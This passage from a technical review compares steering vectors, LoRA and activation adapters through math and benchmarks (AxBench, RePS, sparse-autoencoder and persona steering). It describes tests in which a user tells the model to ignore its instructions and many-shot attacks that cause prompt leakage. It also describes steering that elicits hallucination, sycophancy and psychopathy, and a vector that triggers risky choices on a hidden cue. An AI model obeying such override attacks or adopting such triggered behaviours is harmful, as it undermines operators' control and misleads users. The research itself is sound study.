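To keep the algebra simple, suppose the adapter modifies a matrix whose output is added directly to the residual stream, such as the last matrix of the feed-forward block. If h is the input to that matrix, the adapter adds BAh to the hidden state, whereas a steering vector adds v. *Why Steering Works* (2026) describes the vector as a change to the layer's bias, which the layer adds regardless of its input. In the expression Wh + b, the adapter therefore changes W and the vector changes b.

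Write h̄ for the average of h over all the tokens that the operator wants to steer. Multiplying by BA is linear, so

BAh = BAh̄ + BA(h − h̄)

The term BAh̄ is the average shift, which is the same for every token. The rest is variation, and it averages to zero. Now take the mean squared distance between the adapter's shift and v as the measure of how badly v copies the adapter:

mean of ‖BAh − v‖² = ‖BAh̄ − v‖² + mean of ‖BA(h − h̄)‖²

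Only the first term on the right depends on v, and it is zero when v = BAh̄. The best constant vector is therefore the average shift, and no choice of v can reproduce any of the variation around that average.

Kunda and colleagues, who turn adapters into vectors, derive the same average and bound the error from using it. The mean squared error is at most L²Q²/2, where L is the greatest distance between any two hidden states in the data and Q is the fastest rate at which the adapter's shift changes as the hidden state changes. A vector can therefore replace the adapter with little error if the hidden states are similar or if the shift barely changes between them.

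### One adapter, two pairs of inputs

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, (h₁, h₂), and let A = (1, 0) and B be the column (0, 2). The adapter then adds (0, 2h₁) to the hidden state. If h₁ is positive in formal requests and negative in casual ones, and raising h₂ makes the answer more formal, the adapter makes answers more formal for formal requests and more casual for casual ones.

Suppose a formal request produces the state (1, 3) and a casual one produces (−1, 3). The update shifts these states by (0, 2) and (0, −2), or +b and −b. The average shift is zero, so the best constant vector is also zero. Using v = (0, 2) instead would match the update exactly on the formal request but miss by 4 on the casual one. The mean squared error would be 8, twice the error from leaving the model unchanged.

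If the same adapter receives (0.9, 3) and (1.1, −2), both from formal requests, the shifts are (0, 1.8) and (0, 2.2). The best constant vector is (0, 2), which misses each shift by 0.2. The mean squared shift is 4.04 and the mean squared error is 0.04, so the vector captures 99% of the adapter's effect. The large change in the second number, from 3 to −2, doesn't affect the shift because A gives that number zero weight.

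The same adapter is irreplaceable on one pair of inputs and almost redundant on the other, which means that the question can't be settled by looking at the adapter alone. For any rank-1 adapter the shift is a fixed direction multiplied by a number that depends on the input. If that number has average μ and standard deviation σ, the best constant captures

μ² / (μ² + σ²)

of the mean squared shift. At σ = μ this is half.

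This formula implies that a constant vector copies conditional behaviours poorly. Suppose an adapter adds a refusal direction at full strength to one request in twenty and nothing to the rest. The best constant is one-twentieth of that direction, applied to every request, and it captures 5% of the mean squared shift. It would barely affect the requests that the model should refuse, and it would push all the others slightly toward refusal.

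### Trained adapters that act almost like constants

Some real adapters are close to the easy case. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied models that learn something their training examples imply but never state. In one task, the model learns to choose the riskier of two options in made-up scenarios that don't label either option as risky, and then has to say whether it is a risk-taker. The researchers trained a rank-64 adapter on a single layer of Google's Gemma 3 12B and recorded what the adapter added at the last 20 tokens of both a training example and a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar.

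They then compared these 40 shifts in pairs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite directions. Its absolute value was nearly always close to 1, so the adapter used essentially one of its 64 available directions, even on a passage unrelated to its training.

This test doesn't show that the shift is constant, because the absolute value of cosine similarity ignores both sign and length. An adapter that alternated between +b and −b, or switched on and off, would also pass. Better evidence comes from adding a fixed vector unconditionally, with the adapter's average direction and a matching length. In a task that involved describing an unnamed function such as 3x + 2, this vector reproduced much of the learned behaviour at early layers, although its results varied more and generalised less well than the adapter's. Shifts split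 evenly between +b and −b would have cancelled out in the average, so most of them presumably point the same way.

The average change may be large because the fine-tuning data is narrow. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as documents full of false facts about baking cakes. They measured how fine-tuning had changed the hidden states at the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts, and averaged the changes at each position. Adding one of these averages to the model's hidden states while it answered ordinary questions produced text much like the fine-tuning data.

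Their explanation is that when all the training examples share a theme, the model can improve its predictions by always representing that theme. To test this, they removed the average change from three small models by restoring the original model's values along that direction. All three then predicted the fine-tuning documents worse, and two predicted unrelated text better. Mixing in one unrelated text for every ten training documents considerably weakened the average change, and models given broad chat training showed little or no sign of one.

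A formal tone runs through every training example, so an adapter trained to produce it probably has a large constant part. That part also acts on unrelated text, so an adapter that is mostly constant will affect other requests much as a vector does.

### How a constant shift can have varying effects

The split between average and variation describes the shift only at the layer where it enters. Later layers respond differently to different tokens, so they can make the effect of a constant shift depend on the token. If the next operation is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, adding 2 to an input of 1 raises the output from 1 to 3, but adding 2 to an input of −3 leaves the output at zero.

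Wang and colleagues trained a vector to make the model take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and added it at the last token before the answer whether or not the trigger was there. On new examples of the same kind, accuracy was close to 100%. They suspect that the vector changes the last token's attention queries so that it attends to the trigger, if there is one, and picks up its value. Restoring the original queries from the steered layer onward removed the effect, which fits this account, though they call the evidence preliminary. In a harder test, neither the vector nor an adapter got the model to report that it had such a trigger.

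The constant that best copies the adapter's shift may also differ from the constant that best copies its effect on the output. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of constant on image and video generators rather than language models. They added constants to the original versions of eight generators to try to reproduce the gains from reinforcement learning. Constants set to the average change in hidden states recovered 12–79% of the gain. Constants trained to match the improved model's output recovered 90–96% for the six image generators, and 90% and 112% for the two video generators.

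The averaged constants pointed in nearly the right direction for one preference score but were too small. They pointed in the wrong direction for rendering legible text inside images, where the part of the trained constants at right angles to them kept 96% of the trained constants' gain. The constants don't depend on the prompt, so the original model's layers must be producing the right words for each picture.

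Meral and colleagues have more freedom than a single vector allows, because they give one of their image generators 188 vectors, with separate ones for different layers, for image and text tokens, and for early and late stages of generation. Still, *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* reports a similar result in language models: training a vector at every layer often comes close to matching LoRA on mathematics. The mean squared error sets a firm limit on how closely a constant vector can copy a shift at one layer, but not on how closely it can copy the resulting behaviour.

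### Weight changes and activation changes to first order

Adila, Cooper and colleagues, in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, start from the weight update and ask which change to the activations would have the same effect. They work with the gated feed-forward block that Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use:

feedforward(h) = W_d m, with m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h

The matrices W_g and W_u each turn the hidden state into a longer vector. A non-linear function φ is applied to the first vector, and ⊙ multiplies the result with the second vector entry by entry, so the first acts as a gate on the second. W_d then maps the product back to the original length.

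Suppose an operator adds a small Δh to the hidden state before it enters the block. By the product rule, and ignoring terms in the square of Δh, the output changes by

W_d [φ′(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h ⊙ W_g Δh + φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u Δh]

If training changes the three matrices slightly instead, the output changes by

(ΔW_d)m + W_d [φ′(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h ⊙ (ΔW_g)h + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (ΔW_u)h]

The brackets in the two formulas have the same form, but steering has W_g Δh where the weight update has (ΔW_g)h, and W_u Δh where it has (ΔW_u)h. The steering formula has no counterpart to (ΔW_d)m, the effect of changing the last matrix. This term arises after the gate, where a change to the block's input has only an indirect effect.

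For example, suppose each list in the block holds one number, all three weights are 1, and φ is ReLU, so that a positive h gives h². Raising W_d from 1 to 1.1 adds 0.1 × m to the output, which is 0.4 for a token with h = 2 and 0.9 for a token with h = 3. Changing h by Δh before the block adds about 2hΔh, so matching those amounts takes a Δh of about 0.1 for the first token and 0.15 for the second. No constant Δh matches both amounts. A constant added after the block also fails, because it would have to equal both 0.4 and 0.9.

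The example also shows that "misses" is a little strong for steering before the block. Δh has as many numbers as the block's output, so an operator who could choose a new Δh for each token could usually solve for one that reproduces (ΔW_d)m, though it may be too large for the first-order formula to apply. Adding the correction after the block is much simpler, because the operator can directly add the change that the weight update makes to the block's output.

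### Why they steer at the end of the layer

Even a correction after the feed-forward block misses part of what fine-tuning does. Fine-tuning usually changes the attention block too, and part of that change travels along the residual stream without passing through the feed-forward block. Adila and colleagues therefore place their adapter at the end of the layer, after the feed-forward output has rejoined the stream. They call this position "post-block", with "block" meaning the whole layer. The target there is the hidden state of the fine-tuned model minus that of the original.

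They support the choice with a measurement on a small Llama model, in which the feed-forward output was 40–70% as large as the layer's full output. They infer that steering the feed-forward output alone covers at most 70% of what fine-tuning changes. That doesn't quite follow, because the measurement compares the sizes of two outputs and provides little information about how much fine-tuning changed each one.

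Their appendix has a better argument, which is that an adapter's position matters because it determines the input from which the shift is computed. Adding a given shift just before the feed-forward output is added back to the residual stream gives the same sum as adding it just after. But an adapter on the feed-forward output receives only that output, whereas one at the end of the layer receives the full hidden state. In the extreme case where W_d is zero, the feed-forward output is zero for every token, so an adapter that receives only this output must give every token the same shift, which makes it a steering vector.

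Moving the adapter to the end of the layer has a drawback, because its input then includes the feed-forward output only as part of a sum. Adila and colleagues calculate how closely a linear adapter there can match one that reads the feed-forward output alone. The relative squared error is a weighted average of sin²θ, where each θ is an angle between the patterns that the two adapters can follow across examples. The match would be perfect if every angle were zero, and would lose a quarter of the squared shift if every angle were 30 degrees.

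The argument about position doesn't apply to a fixed vector. Because the vector doesn't depend on its input, adding it just before or just after the residual sum gives the same hidden state, at least in models that don't rescale the feed-forward output in between.

### Functions that only one kind of update can express

A weight update and an activation adapter both vary with the input, but they don't vary in the same ways. Proposition 4.1 in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* shows this for a simplified layer:

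g(x) = x + W₂F(x)

The block adds its output W₂F(x) to the residual stream x, where W₂ is the block's last matrix and F(x) is the input to that matrix. Updating W₂ gives x + (W₂ + δW)F(x), which leaves the x term unchanged. A linear adapter at the end of the layer gives (I + D)(x + W₂F(x)), where D is the adapter's matrix and I is the identity matrix. The adapter can change the x term, but only by applying the same transformation to W₂F(x).

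Their example uses hidden states of two numbers, with F(x) = ReLU(x) and everything on the first axis, so that the layer outputs (x + ReLU(x), 0). Updating the last matrix can put any multiple of ReLU(x) in the second place. The adapter can put any multiple of x + ReLU(x) there. At x = 2 and x = −2, ReLU(x) is 2 and 0, while x + ReLU(x) is 4 and −2. This table gives the closest that each method can get to two targets, by mean squared error, with a fixed vector for comparison:

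| Wanted in second place, at x = 2 and x = −2 | Update to last matrix | Linear activation adapter | Fixed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 1.6 and −0.8 | 1 and 1 |
| 4 and −2 | 4 and 0 | 4 and −2 | 1 and 1 |

Each of the input-dependent methods hits one target and misses the other. The vector misses both, since all it can add is the average.

Using the two together removes the restriction. For any matrix R and any invertible matrix P, choosing D = P − I and δW = P⁻¹R − W₂ gives Px + RF(x). (The published proof has (P − I)⁻¹ in place of P⁻¹, which gives the wrong product, but the conclusion still holds.) Training won't necessarily find this combination. Early on, both updates are driven by the same errors, so they tend to grow in the same output directions and duplicate each other. Adila and colleagues prevent this by forcing the two updates to have orthogonal output directions.

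The proposition depends on holding F fixed. LoRA adapters often change the earlier matrices in the block too, and a block with two ReLU units can output x, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. A real block has thousands of units, so it has ample capacity to approximate its own input. The adapter's restriction is also less strict in practice, because x and W₂F(x) rarely lie in exactly the same directions, so the adapter can partly separate them, though possibly only with very large entries in its matrix. In the simplified layer, neither method can reproduce everything the other can, but the proposition does not show how large the difference is in a full model.

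### How far the equivalence reaches

Adila and colleagues derive an equivalence between weight updates and shifts recomputed for every token. Their main adapter, h + W₂φ(W₁h), uses two small trained matrices and belongs with the activation adapters. Replacing it with a constant vector brings back the original limit, in which the vector supplies the average of the target shift but not the variation. They also train a version with one constant vector per layer, which does well on several tasks, but the theory doesn't predict this experimental result.

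Their analysis is also local, as they acknowledge, and may fail when the changes are large. In the one-number block, moving h from 2 to 2.1 raises the output by 0.41, against a first-order estimate of 0.4. Moving it from 2 to 3 raises the output by 5, against an estimate of 4. Making the change ten times as large therefore makes the error a hundred times as large. Kunda and colleagues show that the corresponding error for an adapter is at most proportional to the square of the adapter's strength, multiplied by a measure of how sharply the hidden state curves as the strength grows, so doubling the strength may quadruple the error.

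Adila and colleagues support the first-order view by noting that linear adapters did about as well as non-linear ones on a sentence-completion test, in models of 1.7 billion parameters and up. This shows that the adapter can be simple, but the shifts could still have been large, because a linear adapter can make large shifts.

How small a change has to be also depends on its direction. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) measures the curvature of the steering effect along different directions around a difference-in-means vector. In a few "sharp" directions, tiny changes to the vector cause large changes in behaviour that vary by input. These directions made up 1–5% of the vector's squared length, but steering along them moved behaviour the wrong way in 53–100% of cases. Removing them barely changed the vector's direction (cosine similarity above 0.974) and typically cut the curvature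 to a quarter. Two vectors can therefore copy an adapter's average shift with about the same mean squared error and still steer the model quite differently.

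## Benchmarks of behaviour control on the same concepts

The theory shows how closely a vector can copy a given adapter, but not how often a vector is too limited to produce the behaviours people want. Measuring that requires experiments that test every method on the same behaviours and grade the answers in the same way. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) was the first large comparison of this kind, and several later studies reuse its concepts or scoring.

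### How AxBench works

The benchmark has four settings: layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B, two chat models that Google released in 2024. Each setting has 500 concepts, short descriptions such as "references to academic papers and their formatting". The steered model has to answer an ordinary instruction and include the concept in its answer. In one case, it has to explain natural selection while including "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences".

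Each concept has 144 training examples, half of which contain the concept. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote that half. The other half are the Gemma model's answers to a separate set of instructions. The data costs less than a cent per concept.

For the test, the steered model answers ten new instructions in at most 128 tokens each. GPT-4o-mini then scores each answer much as in Yang and colleagues' SteerScope, with 0, 1 or 2 each for the concept, the instruction and fluency. The harmonic mean of the three can take only five values:

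| The three scores, in any order | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 1.33 | 1.2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 2, 0 | 1.33 | 0 |

Lowering one of a perfect answer's scores from 2 to 1 reduces its overall score from 2 to 1.5, and lowering that score to 0 reduces the overall score to 0. A prompted answer on natural selection got 1 for the concept and 2 for the other criteria, so its overall score was 1.5.

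No answer can score between 0 and 1, so a method that averages 0.239 can have scored above zero on at most 24% of its answers. At least 76% therefore failed completely on at least one of the three criteria.

### The scores

Here are the results for the methods that matter to the trade-off:

| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
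| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Plain trained vector | 0.026 | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

LoReFT is a low-rank activation adapter from the ReFT family. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained without labels to rebuild each hidden state from a few of the many thousands of directions in its dictionary. An operator can use one of those directions, called a feature, as a steering vector.

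Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which learns a single direction w. During training, it computes

a = ReLU(h·w)

for every token in a text, which measures how far the token's hidden state points along w. It averages the k largest of these values and adds that multiple of w to every hidden state. Gradient descent then adjusts w to make the answers with the concept more probable, with a penalty on the values of a outside the top k. The same direction therefore has to detect the concept and also produce it.

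At test time, ReFT-r1 drops the automatic strength and uses h + αw, which makes it an ordinary steering vector. It takes more compute to prepare than difference-in-means, but the same compute to serve. It still closes 81% of the average gap between difference-in-means and LoRA (0.304 of 0.376).

The choice of layer explains much of the remaining gap between ReFT-r1 and LoRA. For each model, the researchers trained LoRA on the same four layers in both settings, so its scores hardly change between them. ReFT-r1 acts on a single layer and scores much higher at the earlier of the two tested. At that layer, it nearly matches LoRA on the 2B model (0.633 against 0.637) and slightly outperforms it on the 9B model (0.630 against 0.602). An operator would normally choose the better layer, so ReFT-r1's average across both layers understates how well it can perform.

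Gradient training alone doesn't guarantee a good vector, though. The plain trained vector in the last row also came from gradient descent on the answers with the concept, and it did worst in the table.

Prompting beat the vectors and the adapters on average, but nearly all of its lead came from the 9B model. On the 2B model, it was level with LoReFT. A larger model follows instructions better, which raises prompting's score but helps LoRA little.

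The benchmark also tests whether each method can detect a concept in existing text. Difference-in-means came first, with an AUROC of 0.942. AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it. A vector that detects a concept very well can therefore still be poor at producing it. Meral and colleagues found something similar in image generators, where the average change in hidden states was often a poor substitute for a constant trained on the output.

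### Whom the design favours

The vectors had one clear advantage, which was that their steering strength was tuned for each concept. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths, picked the best on five of the ten instructions and reported the score on the other five. They didn't tune a strength for prompting or the adapters, although an adapter's update can be scaled just as a vector can. The vectors still scored lower, so the tuning can't explain the ranking.

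The tuning method also put the trained vectors at a disadvantage. To save computation, the researchers chose the vectors' training settings, such as the learning rate, based on how well the vectors detected concepts. The results show that detection is a poor guide to steering. LoRA and LoReFT avoided this problem because they can't detect concepts.

The training data also seems badly suited to difference-in-means. Its two halves respond to different instructions and were written by different models, so subtracting their means leaves both differences in the vector. For a programming concept, the vector will partly represent code in general and the difference between GPT-4o-mini's style and Gemma's. Yang and colleagues avoided this by having both answers in a pair respond to the same instruction. The score of 0.239 is probably lower than a carefully made difference-in-means vector would get,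 though nothing in AxBench shows by how much.

LoRA was also weaker than it could have been, because its adapters changed only the attention block's output matrix in four layers. A common setup changes all seven matrices in every layer.

A stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the prompt for each concept, sometimes with examples. It was told to write prompts that would make the model mention the concept even where this "seems out of context", which is almost exactly what the first judging criterion rewards. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge, so any bias toward its own phrasing could have raised the scores. But it also wrote the adapters' training examples, so prompting wasn't the only method to benefit.

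A more serious limitation is the benchmark's narrow range of concepts. They come from automatic descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge lean towards individual words and miss higher-level ideas. Most of the tasks amount to bringing up an unrelated subject, so they barely test control over tone or restraint, or whether the operator can get half as much of a behaviour. The second criterion is also lenient. The judge checks only whether the answer is on the same topic as the instruction, so a wrong explanation of natural selection can still get full marks.

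Gemma 2 is also two years old, and models have become much better at following instructions since then. Prompting scored much higher on the 9B model than on the 2B model, which suggests that its lead would be larger on newer models unless steering vectors improve too.

### RePS: the same vector with better training

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), several of whom had worked on AxBench, suspected that the vectors' training objective was at fault. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* proposes a new objective, RePS (reference-free preference steering), which uses pairs of answers to the same instruction. In one example, the concept is online gambling and the instruction asks about minor noble houses in *A Song of Ice and Fire*. One answer is a plain list, and the other is a paragraph full of references to slot machines and roulette chips.

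BiPO, the slow method in Weng and colleagues' comparison, also learns from pairs, but it keeps the steered model close to the original. Wu and colleagues argue that this defeats the purpose when the original model would almost never write the wanted answer. RePS instead tries to increase

Δ = β·log p(y_c)/|y_c| − log p(y)/|y|

Here y_c is the answer with the concept, y is the plain answer, p is the probability that the steered model gives each answer, and |y| is a length in tokens. The weight β is the original model's log-probability for y minus its log-probability for y_c, with a minimum of 1. The weight is therefore large when the original model would be very unlikely to write y_c.

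The other half of the objective trains the vector to suppress the concept. It removes the vector's direction from the hidden state,

h' = h − ReLU(h·w)·w/‖w‖²

and then favours the plain answer. With w = (1, 0), a hidden state of (3, 2) becomes (0, 2), while (−3, 2) stays as it is, because it doesn't point towards the concept. For adapters, which have no single direction to remove, the researchers use negative strengths instead.

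They also made two changes for every objective they tested. They drew the steering strength at random from a list during training, so that the vector would work at more than one strength, and they chose training settings by steering score. At test time, they chose among 14 strengths for LoRA and LoReFT as well, which removed the asymmetry in AxBench. In the table, "ordinary" training means raising the probability of the answers with the concept, and the Gemma-2 column averages the four AxBench settings.

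| Method | Training | Gemma-2, 2B and 9B | Gemma-3 12B | Gemma-3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | None | 0.894 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Vector | Ordinary | 0.650 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| Vector | RePS | 0.720 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA | Ordinary | 0.640 | 0.943 | 0.974 |
| LoRA | RePS | 0.714 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| LoReFT | Ordinary | 0.751 | 0.714 | 0.129 |
| LoReFT | RePS | 0.770 | 0.651 | 0.436 |

The vector with ordinary training scored 0.650, compared with 0.026 in AxBench for a vector trained on nearly the same objective. Random strengths and better tuning must account for most of this difference, while RePS itself added only another 0.07. LoRA with ordinary training gained only 0.025 over its AxBench score, even though its strength could now be chosen. The large gap between trained vectors and adapters in AxBench therefore came mainly from how the vectors were trained and tuned.

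On Gemma-2, the vector and LoRA score about the same under either objective. On the larger Gemma-3 models the vector scores much higher, but probably more because of the tuning than the methods. For the Gemma-2 models, the search tried the same two learning rates for LoRA as for the vector, 0.04 and 0.08. The highest rate that AxBench had tried for LoRA was 0.005. LoRA on the 12B model also ended up with rates in that high range. Wu and colleagues say that a more exhaustive search might give better results for both adapters. They also say in their appendix that they left LoReFT out of the 27B benchmark because tuning it would take too many runs, so the two LoReFT scores reported there deserve little weight.

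RePS clearly outperforms ordinary training on Gemma-2, but on Gemma-3 it raises the vector's score by only 0.011 and 0.041. The Gemma-3 gains could be due to chance, because repeated runs with identical settings differed by up to 0.05 in their best scores and the main experiments used one random seed.

Prompting still leads on every model except the smallest. On that 2B model, the RePS vector beats prompting at layer 10 (0.756 against 0.698), and LoRA and LoReFT beat it in both settings. The vector reaches 83% of the prompting score at the better layer of the 9B model, and 83% and 82% on the two Gemma-3 models. Scores are higher across methods on Gemma-3, partly because those answers could run to 768 tokens. The researchers had found that longer answers tend to score better, and they suspect that the judge is biased towards them.

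A bias in AxBench's original data may have favoured prompting. For mathematical concepts, AxBench trains methods on mathematics problems but tests them on general instructions, so the trained methods have to handle unfamiliar input. Prompting avoids this problem because it uses no training data. For Gemma-3, prompting still won after these examples were replaced with answers to general instructions.

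The better vectors take five to eight minutes to train per concept, compared with seconds for difference-in-means. Before that, the researchers ran 72 training trials for each combination of method and objective on the Gemma-2 models and 168 on the Gemma-3 models. They used only three concepts for these trials and reused the settings for all the others, so an operator with many behaviours could spread that computation across them. An operator who wants only one behaviour can't spread it, so a prompt that takes a single call to another model is hard to beat.

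### Keeping a concept out of the answer

To test whether steering can reduce a concept's presence in answers, Wu and colleagues rewrote the instructions to invite the concept and then applied the vector with a negative strength. They replaced the concept score s with 2 − s, so that an answer free of the concept gets 2.

Prompting did better again, averaging 1.42 on the Gemma-2 settings against 1.02 for the RePS vector. On the 27B model the scores were 1.26 and 1.03. The comparison included only vectors, so the results don't show how an adapter would perform.

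The ranking changed when the user told the model to ignore its instructions. For this test the researchers used 20 formatting rules, such as replying in capital letters or with emojis, and tried to stop the model from following them. These are the scores on the two larger models, with the operator's prompt placed before the user's request:

| Method | Gemma-3 12B | Gemma-3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.427 | 0.275 |
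| Vector, ordinary training | 0.728 | 0.700 |
| Vector, RePS | 0.870 | 0.734 |

Prompting did worse on the larger model, and Wu and colleagues suggest a model that follows instructions well also follows the attacker's. The user can't override a steering vector in this way, because the vector doesn't appear in the text. Placing the operator's prompt after the user's request made the prompt even weaker against these attacks.

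A different attack fills the input with up to 200 examples of the forbidden behaviour. On the 12B model, the vector resisted this attack about as well as a prompt placed after the request and much better than one placed before it. But when the prompt came after the request, the model sometimes leaked the prompt's contents into its answer.

The vector worked well at suppressing rules about replying in another language, emojis and exclamation marks, but much less well for rules about the passive voice, the past tense and double line breaks. According to the researchers, this is because the model rarely writes emojis unprompted, so the training pairs differ clearly, whereas ordinary answers already contain many paragraph breaks.

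### The case for sparse autoencoders

In response to AxBench's low score for sparse autoencoders, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the features were better than their labels. A language model wrote the labels from text where each feature was active. If a label is wrong, the benchmark tests the feature on an unrelated concept.

They instead labelled features using the tags people had given to Stack Exchange posts. For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and looked for the tag that best matched this activity. They discarded rare tags and any features that seemed to have little influence on the output, and kept the 50 best matches. To steer, they fixed a feature at one value on every token, using cross-validation to choose the best of 20 values for each feature.

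With labels from several of the 11 forums, these features scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA adapters on Gemma-2-9B. Prompting scored higher overall, although the features scored nearly as high on the concept criterion alone. The paper concludes that sparse autoencoders come close to LoRA but remain below prompting, which is a more modest claim than its subtitle's, that they "can outperform simple baselines".

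Even the comparison with LoRA is generous to the features. Jørgensen and Hansen tested features on their new concepts but compared them with adapters trained for AxBench on the old ones. The new labels are simple words such as "dinosaur" and "alcohol", and prompting also improved with them. LoRA would probably have improved too, but Jørgensen and Hansen didn't train adapters on the new labels.

Their method also starts from the features and identifies which concepts they can produce, whereas an operator usually starts from a concept. Wu and colleagues had started from concepts, using each one's training examples to find the feature that detected it best, and the average score was 0.157, slightly below the 0.165 for the features that came with the concepts. The rebuttal shows that some features steer well when their labels are right, but not that there will be a good one for the behaviour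 an operator needs. Jørgensen and Hansen also could not get the approach to steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

They attribute AxBench's low score partly to the benchmark using the same steering strength for all features, but this looks mistaken, because AxBench describes choosing a strength for each concept.

Their examples suggest that the judge may be too strict. One answer steered towards "cavalry" replaced a chicken with a horse, and another steered towards "Spain" wrote a code comment in Spanish. The judge gave both 0 for the concept, so both scored 0 overall. Jørgensen and Hansen also ran a small trial with Danish students, who tended to give some higher scores than GPT-4o-mini. They found no clear sign that the judge favoured one steering method over another. If its errors affect all methods equally, they lower every score without changing the ranking.

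They describe the technique as "*controlled* damage" to the model and think it is more useful for research than for practical applications. Researchers can steer with a feature to test whether its label is correct.

### Fifty behaviours beyond topics

Most of these concepts are topics for the model to mention, so they leave open how well vectors control broader behaviour. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested difference-in-means vectors at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B on 50 behaviours, ranging from punctuation habits to impersonating Albert Einstein. For each behaviour, they wrote five prompts that encourage it and five that discourage it, then combined each prompt with 20 questions to get 200 examples. The baseline was a one-line prompt telling the model who or what to be. GPT-4.1, a larger OpenAI model, rated how strongly each answer showed the behaviour,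 from 0 to 100.

| Kind of behaviour | Example | Vector | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Neuroticism | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour | Sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters | Pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results varied across styles. The steering vector worked well for double spacing, but it often did worse than a prompt at making the model write in capitals.

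Bas and Novak name fine-tuning as a third method in their comparison but report no scores for it. Their study can therefore show where a steering vector performs worse than a prompt, but not whether a fine-tuned adapter would do better.

The vector's small lead on personality and misalignment also disappears once relevance and coherence are counted. Across all behaviours, steered answers averaged 44.0 for relevance to the question and 49.3 for coherence, while prompted answers averaged about 80 and 88. The harmonic mean of the personality score and these two averages is about 56 for the vector and about 85 for prompting. This is a rough estimate, because the relevance and coherence averages cover every kind of behaviour and may include steering strengths that no operator would choose.

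Within the misaligned group, the vector scored more than 60 points above prompting at making the model hallucinate. Bas and Novak take this as a warning that anyone with access to a model's activations can bring out harmful behaviour with very little computation. But the vector's average lead over prompting Llama in that group is under two points, so it must have done worse than prompting on other behaviours, and psychopathy was one of them. Prompting scored lower on this group than on any other in the table, perhaps because safety training makes the model resist such instructions.

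The paper also has some inconsistencies. With 200 examples for each of 50 behaviours, the total should be 10,000, but the text gives 2,000. One caption also lists a different Llama model as the baseline. These inconsistencies make the small differences hard to trust, but the 38-point gap for public figures is much too large to dismiss because of them.

Bas and Novak explain that gap by distinguishing dispositions from knowledge. They argue that a vector can make the model more anxious or more flattering but can't supply the facts of Marie Curie's life. The model must already have those facts, since prompting it to be Curie scored well. Steering with a vector seems to lack a way to call up the right ones at the right time. Neuroticism can affect every answer in much the same way, so one shift may be enough. But answering as Curie takes different facts for a question about her childhood than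 for one about radium, and a constant vector leaves the later layers to select them. An adapter could select them directly by computing a different shift for each question. Training one on the same 50 behaviours would test this explanation.

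## Strength tests: how control and text quality change as the intervention grows

In a strength test, the researcher keeps the vector or adapter fixed, raises the number that multiplies it, and measures both the behaviour and the text quality at each step. A benchmark score usually describes a method at only one strength. AxBench, for example, picks the strength that gives each vector its best overall score, so its main results don't show what happens at lower or higher strengths.

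AxBench also includes curves of this kind, in which the instruction-following score falls steadily as the strength rises. If adapters are more precise than vectors, they should do less damage for the same amount of the behaviour.

### Preference and utility on one scale

*Why Steering Works* plots such curves for vectors, LoRA adapters and ordinary weight updates. It treats all three as changes to one linear step inside a layer:

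h_next = (W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

A vector is the Δb term and a LoRA adapter is the ΔW term. An ordinary weight update can include both terms, and its ΔW has no rank limit. The numbers m₁ and m₂ are the strengths.

The researchers then need measures of behaviour and quality that work for every method. For each request they take two ready-made answers, one with the concept and one without it. If the request is for a restaurant review and the concept is positive sentiment, one answer praises the food and the other complains about it. Let P₊ and P₋ be the probabilities that the model gives to these answers. Then

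preference = log(P₊ / P₋)

utility = log[(P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋)]

Both answers are competent reviews, so their total probability indicates how likely the model is to write a competent review at all. The ratio indicates which kind it favours. This separation assumes that the model's competence doesn't depend on its preference. Here is a made-up example, with probabilities far larger than any real answer would have:

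| Strength | P₊ (praise) | P₋ (complaint) | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.69 | −0.85 |
| Moderate | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.39 | −1.10 |
| High | 0.04 | 0.005 | 2.08 | −3.06 |

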